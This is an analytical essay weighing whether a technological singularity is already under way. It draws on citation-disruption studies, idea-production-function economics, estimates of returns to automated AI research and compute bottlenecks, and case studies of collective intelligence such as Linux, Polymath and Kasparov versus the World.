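In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that new work overturns or replaces old work much less often than it used to. If knowledge grew as fast as the number of papers, this should happen at least as often as before. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index, which is based on later citations. A paper that later authors cite without citing any of the earlier works in its reference list has probably made those works unnecessary, while a paper cited along with them has probably added to them.

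Park, Leahey and Funk scored scientific articles by how later papers cite them, and found that the average score, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science. An article's score is the number of later papers that cite only the article, minus the number that cite both it and its references, divided by the number that cite either or both. If six papers cite only the article, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

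Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that errors in the data drive the result. Databases often lack papers' reference lists, especially for early years. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. This makes early science look extremely disruptive. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappeared when they excluded these records. Park, Leahey and Funk answered that a substantial decline remains even then.

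A further problem is that longer reference lists lower a paper's disruptiveness score, even if the paper is just as original, because a later author who cites it is more likely to cite at least one of its references too. Reference lists have grown, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that in computer science they almost doubled in length between 2015 and 2025. The size of the decline in disruptiveness is therefore very uncertain, and some of the decline is almost certainly an artefact.

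Even a genuine fall in the average would not mean that science as a whole was slowing down. If the number of papers rises by 5 per cent a year and the average contribution of each falls by 3 per cent, the total contribution still rises by nearly 2 per cent a year. Park and his co-authors found that the *number* of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant. If those papers are a fair measure of major advances, then major advances accumulate at a steady pace, and their percentage growth rate falls. (Economists who compare research effort with its results also find that each advance takes more work.)

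In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans suggest that publishing more papers might even hinder progress. They studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They argue that scientists cannot carefully read all the new work, so they fall back on papers that everyone already knows. A new idea then has to compete with so many others that it rarely attracts enough attention to become established.

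The data fit this account. The most cited 0.1 per cent of papers in electrical engineering received 1.5 per cent of the field's citations when it published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000. In large fields generally, the list of most-cited papers hardly changed from year to year, and new papers seldom joined it. However, citations measure attention, and a field could keep citing the same classics while its knowledge advanced in other ways.

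Machine learning looks like an exception, because new ideas spread through it quickly even though the field is huge. One example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Donoho would credit the leaderboards, which let researchers find the best new work without reading everything else. Leaderboards need a score that everyone accepts, and they may also narrow what people study. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, as researchers gathered around deep learning, while topics in physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before.

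Mathematicians have no leaderboard that ranks theorems by how interesting they are. They posted twice as many papers in September 2026 as a year earlier. If Chu and Evans are right, many will respond to the increase by reading authors they already know.

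## Whether progress feeds back strongly enough to run away

Technology helps people develop new technology, but this feedback can be too weak to stop progress from slowing down. Under Premise 1 of the already-here claim, any such feedback is a singularity. Growth economists have an equation that distinguishes weak feedback from strong feedback, and they have estimated its terms for computer chips, the American economy and, more recently, AI research.

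### The idea production function

The equation, which economists call the idea production function, is

dA/dt = c R^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, measured on whatever scale suits the field, such as the number of transistors on a chip. R is research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers or the cost of employing them, and c is a constant that sets the pace.

The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The 4/3 power that Sornette's group found in small open-source teams would be a λ above 1. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the next advance. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as a better compiler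 helps programmers. When it is negative, new discoveries are harder because people have already made the easy ones.

The kind of growth depends on how the number of researchers, R, changes over time. If R stays constant, dA/dt is proportional to A^φ. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, then falls if φ is below 1, and A becomes infinite in finite time only if φ is above 1.

If the number of researchers grows with the population, technology can grow exponentially even when φ is well below 1. Its growth rate settles at λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ at 0.5, φ at 0 and a workforce growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, but only as long as the workforce keeps growing.

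The third possibility is that research effort rises in proportion to technology itself. This could happen if the researchers were programs and A measured how many of them a given set of computers could run. Substituting A for R gives

dA/dt = c A^(λ+φ)

which becomes infinite at a finite date only if λ + φ is greater than 1. Take c = 1 and let A start at 1. If the exponents add up to 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)². If they add up to 1.5, it is A = (1 − t/2)⁻², which is infinite at t = 2.

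| Time | λ + φ = 0.5 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.75 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

In all three columns, progress starts at the same speed and better technology speeds up technological development, so each would count as a singularity under Premise 1. In the first column, though, the percentage growth rate halves by time 2 and falls to a sixth of its starting value by time 10.

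Economists often write the same threshold as a returns ratio, r = λ/(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds 1. The ratio is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With λ at 0.8 and φ at 0.5, r is 1.6, so a loop in which research effort grew as fast as technology would run away.

Research effort might not keep pace. If it rises only as A^γ, the condition becomes γλ + φ > 1. With the same λ and φ and γ = 0.5, the sum is 0.9, so the loop slows down.

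### More researchers for the same growth

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number of researchers is spending on research and development divided by the wages of college graduates.

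The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Keeping that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year. These figures are from the working-paper version of a study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which also found that research productivity fell by around 5 per cent a year for crop yields and for the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

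Some objections concern what to count. For chips, research productivity falls only 8-fold if one weights each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. It falls 352-fold if one counts only Intel and AMD, which were tiny or new in 1971. If the records miss more research in the early years than in later ones, the decline will look too steep. The four economists tried to prevent this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Research productivity may also fall within each product line while people keep opening up new ones. The economists answer with the figure for the whole economy, which includes the new lines and still shows a steep decline.

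A more basic objection is that constant percentage growth is an odd standard. In a post called *Must-Read*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Doubling their density again meant adding far more transistors than the first doubling did, so it is hardly surprising that this took more people. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously.

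This objection is right about the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the calculation of whether progress runs away. That depends on the exponents, which can be estimated roughly from the same figures. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density rose about 3 million-fold. If λ is 1, an 18-fold fall in research productivity over that period implies a φ of about 0.8. In the whole economy, productivity rose perhaps three- or fourfold, so a 41-fold fall in research productivity implies a φ of around −2.

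The two results imply opposite outcomes. If chips could do all the research on chips, so that research effort rose in proportion to chip density, the exponents would add up to about 1.8 and growth would run away. In the whole economy they would add up to about −1, and growth would slow down even if research effort rose in step with technology. Falling research productivity shows that a fixed number of researchers would not produce even exponential growth. It doesn't rule out a runaway, as the chip case shows, though people often cite it as if it did.

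### Why human contributors are the scarce input

Open-source software and scientific publication plausibly raise several terms of the equation. Free access to earlier work lets more of A contribute to the next advance, which may raise φ. Public repositories let people see what others are doing, which may reduce duplication and raise λ. Donoho's instant reproduction of results mostly raises c. A higher c makes everything happen sooner, but in the first column of the table, progress would still follow the same slowing curve in less time.

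None of this makes R grow in proportion to A. Copying a code library a million times costs almost nothing, but the maintainer who reviews changes to it can't be copied. Open source and science have both grown mainly because more people take part, each about as productive as before. When research effort grows with the workforce in this way, the natural outcome is exponential growth.

The research workforce can grow faster than the population for a long time. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. But this growth has to end before scientists would outnumber people, a point Price called "scientific doomsday".

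Better technology can also increase research effort indirectly. It once did so by feeding more people, until birth rates fell, and it still makes societies richer, so they can spend some of the money on laboratories. Tools that save researchers' time also add to effective research effort. These effects make γ positive, but a defender of the already-here claim would have to show that γλ + φ exceeds 1. The roughly constant percentage growth in Software Heritage and in scientific publications suggests that the sum does not exceed 1, at least for the quantities measured in those databases.

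### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If the feedback loop were already running away across the economy, the national accounts should show it. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, worked out what signs to look for, using a model in which computers and software ("information capital") improve rapidly while labour and other inputs do not. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, cheap computing eventually makes little difference, because people still need things software can't provide and the scarce inputs limit growth. If it is above 1, information capital comes to dominate production and growth keeps accelerating.

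Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Little seemed to happen for decades, but growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. This is a Type I explosion, so growth never becomes infinite. Wages also grow ever faster, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, applied six tests to American data. Two were weakly positive and four were negative or ambiguous. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year, which occurred in his simulation when capital's share of income passed 80 per cent. At its recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), kept the conclusion that the singularity is not near.

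Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now keeps an updated version, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's six.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | No break from recent levels |
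| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, as the ratio might fall instead |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| The accounts miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out until better data exist |

Of the 12 indicators, two count as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong results are weaker than they sound, because both are shares that continue an old upward trend. Such a share can qualify as strong evidence because the lab compares recent values with a range centred on the 2010 level. Growth in output and productivity, which runaway progress would have to raise, is still near its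 usual level.

Someone who thinks the singularity is already here could object that national accounts barely count free software, because nobody pays for it. Nordhaus's last test partly answers this. Companies use most software to make other things, so if uncounted improvements in software were transforming production, measured productivity would rise unusually fast in the industries that use it. Up to 2014, he found no such rise across those industries. The test is less useful against the idea that a runaway has begun inside a few AI laboratories, because the effects of such a runaway might take years to reach the rest of the economy.

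### Thorstad's case and a reply

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the evidence for a coming singularity is much too weak to support such a strong claim. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the hypothesis he disputes is that artificial agents will become able to raise their own general intelligence, that this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude, and that the result will be a break in human history.

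Thorstad mainly disputes the second part. He cites the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips as a sign that self-improving machines would also run out of easy gains. He adds that one slow component can hold back a whole system, and that energy, money and physics all impose limits. He also doubts that better hardware brings proportionally better intelligence. The largest processors had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks.

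The last point depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, Thorstad cannot show that intelligence grows slowly, nor can his opponents show that it grows fast.

Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", according to which any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it briefly with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat more intelligent than the average person and designed a computer, which the average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about one level of intelligence, whereas a sustained explosion needs the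 thesis to hold at every higher level. He also notes that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and did not design a computer. Bostrom argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months, so greater effort would bring faster doubling. The chip data contradict his premise, because design effort was rising throughout.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer the sceptics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They take the hypothesis to be that progress will be rapid for a period once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Thorstad's paper as a reason to ignore the danger. But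 showing that a change of pace can be dangerous does little to support the claim that the singularity is already here.

The second half of their reply is empirical. Thorstad draws on hardware and research in general, while they focus on machine learning and model when its growth would feed back strongly enough to run away. By default they assume that the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power (γ = 1). A reader of the draft objected that copies of one AI system are not like new colleagues, because they all have the same ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less able people. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a firm staffed entirely by one person's duplicates would share all her blind spots, and neither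 of them had data on the question.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Software is the most plausible place for research effort to rise in proportion to technology. If AI systems did all the research on AI, making them twice as efficient to run would let the same computers run twice as many researchers. Whether this feedback would run away depends on r.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) contains some of the most widely used estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents them alongside Tadepalli's own and several others, including two by Davidson (one with Daniel Eth and one with Tom Houlden) and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

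| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Growth of output and inputs in several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

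Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average Ho and Whitfill's figures and get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of about −0.01, which sum to 1.39. If these central values are right, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and the formula gives infinite software quality after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues reject that last result because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

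The timing is less certain than the threshold. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which most economists would doubt. With λ reduced to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up after nearly two years.

The estimates of r also have problems. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort. They also used years in which computing power was growing very fast, so they may have credited better software with some gains that came from bigger computers, which would make their estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

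Tadepalli objects to the equation itself. If only the total amount of research effort matters, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and splits AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks without increasing the number of automated researchers.

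He estimates a returns ratio of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency ratio is only just above 1 because the efficiency of AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of AI companies about 2.4-fold. If the staff had grown 2.6-fold for the same efficiency gain, the ratio would have been below 1. When he varied all his inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

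Davidson and Houlden are more confident. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. All these forecasts concern a loop in which AI does nearly all the research. Nobody has estimated an r above 1 for a loop that depends on human volunteers and scientists, and r would not settle whether such a loop runs away, because the number of people does not rise in proportion to the technology.

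### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers had to share the same machines, most of them might spend their time waiting.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the answer depends on whether computing power and research labour are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully, and the condition for a runaway is still λ + φ > 1. If they are complements, the supply of computing power caps research effort, however many researchers there are. As in the case of fixed R, growth then runs away only if φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high φ fairly implausible, since it would mean that a constant number of human researchers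 could have set off an explosion without AI.

One study examined how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computers from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Its first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. Its second model assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

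The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions. The data are also poor. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two, in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and r falls to about a third of its former value. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would drop to 0.63, well below the threshold.

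A bottleneck might still leave room for a very large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a version of the argument in which the inputs are only mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. The formula is the same kind as the one for code and human review, but the ceiling is far higher because the scarce input matters less. The difference between this and a finite-time singularity would matter little to most people living through it, but with φ below 1, progress would eventually slow down.

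Researchers might also get around the bottleneck by drawing better conclusions from small experiments or working on problems that need fewer experiments, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But large training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers can't produce a run's results before it finishes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same kind of objection in its title.

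The supply of computers need not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two more feedback loops. Advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Both loops are much older than AI. Chemists have long used physicists' instruments, and taxes on industry have funded universities, but this did not stop American productivity growth from peaking in the 1950s.

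## Whether a network of people can be a greater-than-human intelligence

Vinge's definition of a singularity requires a greater-than-human intelligence, not a particular rate of growth. In 1993 Vinge listed four ways such an intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a superhuman computer, biologists might improve the human brain, or people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. The fourth was that large networks of computers "and their associated users" might "wake up". If the programmers and scientists who work together online already form such an entity, the claim that a singularity is already here meets Vinge's main condition without any superhuman machine.

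### What "wake up" might require

Vinge never defines "greater-than-human intelligence". He discusses networks as a form of "intelligence amplification", which he thought was probably an easier road to superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing. He wrote that whenever people get better at finding information or passing it on, they have in some sense increased their natural intelligence. He suggested treating a team on a local network as a "combination organism", and he thought people were making faster progress with the internet than with any other amplification project he listed.

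Vinge cannot have thought that just any advantage over individuals would count as a network "waking up." He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, yet he still expected the singularity no earlier than 2005.

The phrase might also require the network to become a single thing. In one version of Vinge's essay, the network and its users wake up as one "entity" rather than several "entities". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel compared the internet to a very young child who cannot yet tell herself apart from the outside world. He expected it to mature into a largely autonomous mind within a couple of decades.

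Vinge also expected superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Programmers who discuss a change by email, or scientists who read each other's papers, still communicate only as fast as writing allows.

Finally, "wake up" suggests consciousness. Nobody has a test for whether a network is conscious, so this meaning cannot help either side.

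### Heylighen's global brain

In 2007 Heylighen described in more detail how a network of people might come to work like a mind. He begins with friction, by which he means anything that wastes effort or information. Competition favours people who get more from the same resources, so friction tends to fall. A story loses details each time neighbours retell it, while a forwarded email arrives intact. He estimates that a courier on horseback carried letters at about 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph operator sent about 3, and the best fibre-optic cables of 2007 carried billions. With so little lost at each step, one person's work can reach many others.

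It also puts people in each other's way. They can reduce these conflicts with rules, as drivers do, but Heylighen emphasizes stigmergy, in which people coordinate by responding to what others have left behind. An animal that pushes through tall grass flattens some of it, which makes the route easier for the next animal, and repeated use creates a path that no animal planned. On the web, people link to pages they find useful, and Google's original ranking method used those links to guide other people to the same pages. Stigmergy can also produce something new. A Wikipedia editor sees a gap in an article and fills it, often without communicating with the people who wrote the rest. Heylighen also cites open-source software and scientific papers.

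The users then improve the shared medium, since they all benefit from a better one, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Eventually the medium begins to direct its users, as a trail does once it becomes a road with markings and signals. For example, a site that once only stored code might test every change automatically and warn maintainers about flaws.

Heylighen sees the same mechanisms in the brain. Connections between neurons grow stronger with successful use. According to one theory of consciousness, parts of the brain put their results into a shared workspace where other parts can use them, and he thinks the web provides such a workspace for people. But a similar mechanism need not produce a similar level of intelligence. Ants, which Heylighen takes as his model, also strengthen trails by using them, yet an ant colony is not more intelligent than a person.

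He thought the global brain had yet to arrive. He wrote that the internet still lacked the more advanced ways of coordinating people, and that a discovery posted online was more likely to be lost among irrelevant material than to change the world. His date of around 2040 summarizes other writers' forecasts, which ranged from 2005 to about 2062, and he put little weight on it. He cared more about the kind of change, which he compared to single cells joining to form the first multicellular organisms. He considered open source and scientific publication early parts of this process, which was still decades from producing a global brain.

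### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is strongest on tasks that split into parts its members can work on at the same time. Adding minds or organizing them better can improve it.

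A network of people could qualify only as a collective superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a system whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's scientific community is a current cognitive system, so it cannot vastly outperform itself, though it might well qualify when compared with the scholars of 900 BC. The claim that superintelligence is already here therefore needs an earlier baseline, and its supporters would have to justify choosing it.

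Bostrom also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a network of people might build a quality superintelligence, but the network would not have been one beforehand.

### Four cases

*Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021) calls a system collectively intelligent if its parts have some agency or ability to respond to their surroundings, and if this is central to how the whole becomes intelligent. A community of programmers meets both conditions, as do the groups in the following cases, but a body of code fails the first.

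No one person knows enough to write Wikipedia. But its rules forbid original research, so its editors compile what other people have found. They also miss errors. In May 2005, someone edited the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler to falsely link him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the claim stayed there for about four months. Heylighen expects users to keep good text and remove bad text, but this works only where someone who knows better happens to read the page.

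Thousands of programmers have written the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel, far more than one person could produce. Besides stigmergy, they use direct discussion and a hierarchy. They argue on mailing lists, and maintainers pass accepted changes up to Linus Torvalds, who has the final say. In 2016 they fixed a flaw nicknamed Dirty COW, which had let ordinary users take full control of a computer. Torvalds wrote in a note with the fix that he had tried to correct the flaw eleven years earlier, but that developers had undone his change because it caused problems on IBM mainframes. Both changes had been in the project's archive since they were made.

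The Polymath Project began in January 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted a problem on his blog and invited readers to contribute partial ideas. He wanted a more elementary proof of the theorem that, roughly, any sizeable part of a large enough many-dimensional grid contains a complete line. Within about six weeks, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments and found such a proof.

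A later Polymath group worked on the gaps between prime numbers. Yitang Zhang, working alone, had proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The group refined his method and reduced the distance to 4,680. James Maynard then reached 600 with a different method, and the group used his ideas to get down to 246. The group improved both methods substantially, but each had come from an individual.

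**Kasparov against the World.** In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against a team that anyone could join. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, according to *kasparov versus the world*, an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen. Typically more than 5,000 of them voted on each move, and the team played the most popular choice. Once, 2.4 per cent of the votes went to illegal moves. Yet the World Team played so well that Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than into any other, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning.

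Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers. She read the public forum, corresponded with strong players and kept an online tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each, so that people didn't have to analyse lines that others had already refuted. She found the team's surprising tenth move herself, but other ideas came from strangers. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she credits a strong 26th move to someone who posted as "Yasha".

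Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, announced that Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign. The team's coordination had been fragile. Krush and Regan estimate that casual voters cast 90 to 95 per cent of the votes, and the forum's analysis would have been wasted if nobody had brought its conclusions to them. The team followed every one of Krush's recommendations between moves 10 and 50, and the balance swung decisively to Kasparov after move 51. The timing suggests that her role mattered, though the position may also have become harder to play. Voting was also easy to abuse. Richard Bean, who wrote about the game that year, noted that voters eventually needed only a valid email address.

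### How much the crowd contributed

A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought the crowd had done very little. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. Suppose half the voters choose among them at random and the other half divide equally between two expert recommendations. Each recommended move then gets about 27 per cent of the vote, and every other move gets less than 2 per cent. The crowd can therefore play sensibly even if most of its members add nothing. The player would have bet on three weaker grandmasters against Kasparov if the three could confer and had a day for each move.

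Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and a fair number had made significant ones, and that Krush had brought them together. Krush's account supports this. But even if Nielsen is right, only a small part of the 50,000 people did the serious analysis. This fits the evidence from open source, where Sornette's team found that adding people helped mainly in small groups.

More recent games suggest that a larger crowd does not solve the problem. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 players in 2024. The following year, more than 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35 per cent of the players voted to give away a piece on the fifth move, and that a sound alternative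 won by only 700 votes.

None of these crowds beat the champion it faced. The World, a network of tens of thousands of people, failed to beat Kasparov two years after a single computer, Deep Blue, had beaten him in a six-game match. In chess, at least, a machine had surpassed the best human player.

### Whether many minds add up to a better one

Chess is hard for a crowd because the players must agree on each move. *Superintelligence 5* gives a simpler example. Someone who could think and act ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would finish only a little sooner than one. Groups must also divide their work and communicate. The post concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one could, at least as well. Groups benefit from members who know different things and approach problems differently,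 but a single fast mind could also try several approaches.

One reader of the post argued that the number of people matters little. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and produced Newton, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that earlier scientists had easier problems to solve, and that people choose those times and places as examples because Newton or Aristotle lived there. Nobody in the discussion had data that could separate these explanations, so the lack of Mozarts is weak evidence. The prime-gap case is better evidence because it shows one group quickly improving two methods it had not found itself.

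Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* suggests the stricter test of whether people can recognize any of a system's decisions as mistakes. An ordinary chess player can't do this with a modern chess program, and should assume that any strange move it makes is a good one. People in general couldn't do it with a superintelligence, but they clearly can with companies. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because outsiders had seen the mistakes for years.

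Open source also fails this test. A single programmer can find an error in Linux and be right about it, and open source couldn't work as it does without such corrections. A reply to the comment objects that the test is relative, since some people or institutions might be able to correct a system that others can't. That is true, but Vinge's definition compares the system with humans in general.

### One goal and one memory

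Another objection is that a network, unlike a mind, has no goals or memory of its own. The claim about memory is the weaker part, because Wikipedia and Linux keep more exact records of their past than any brain does. But they lack a dependable way to bring the right record to someone's attention, as the Linux vulnerability Dirty COW showed.

A bigger problem is that nobody can set a common goal for open source as a whole. Volunteers, chip makers and cloud companies all contribute to Linux for their own reasons, and if they disagree badly enough, some of them can fork it. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations, including their computers, already have preferences and a great deal of power to pursue them. This describes a company fairly well, because its managers can set a common goal.

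Heylighen would answer that stigmergy works without a common plan, and that no part of the brain understands the whole either. Vinge thought that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of very capable parts. So a network need not have a single inner voice. But the parts of a brain share one body and have to settle on what it does next, whereas open-source programmers can pursue incompatible projects indefinitely. That freedom is useful to them, but it is also a reason to doubt that they form one entity. The World Team came closest of the four groups to acting as one, but it needed a vote and a coordinator to do so.

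### The argument that intelligence has always been social

Groups were better than individuals at many tasks long before the internet. AI Impacts lists experiments going back to 1924, when a researcher found that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. In 1932, groups of four solved many more reasoning problems than people working alone. On the hardest problems, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually spotted the mistake. But larger groups were not always better. In a 1952 experiment based on twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

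If outperforming an individual were enough, superhuman intelligence would be thousands of years old. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) accept this and argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways for minds to work together rather than from better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let each generation start from what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could coordinate people for longer than a lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

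They expect AI to continue this sequence. Language models learn from what people have written, so the three see them as a new form of social intelligence. They also cite their own research on two reasoning models, which appeared to work through hard problems by simulating arguments between different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this behaviour, the models became more accurate. The three therefore expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people and even more AI agents, rather than in one giant mind. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related criticism that most AI benchmarks test an agent working alone and so treat the isolated individual as the standard of intelligence.

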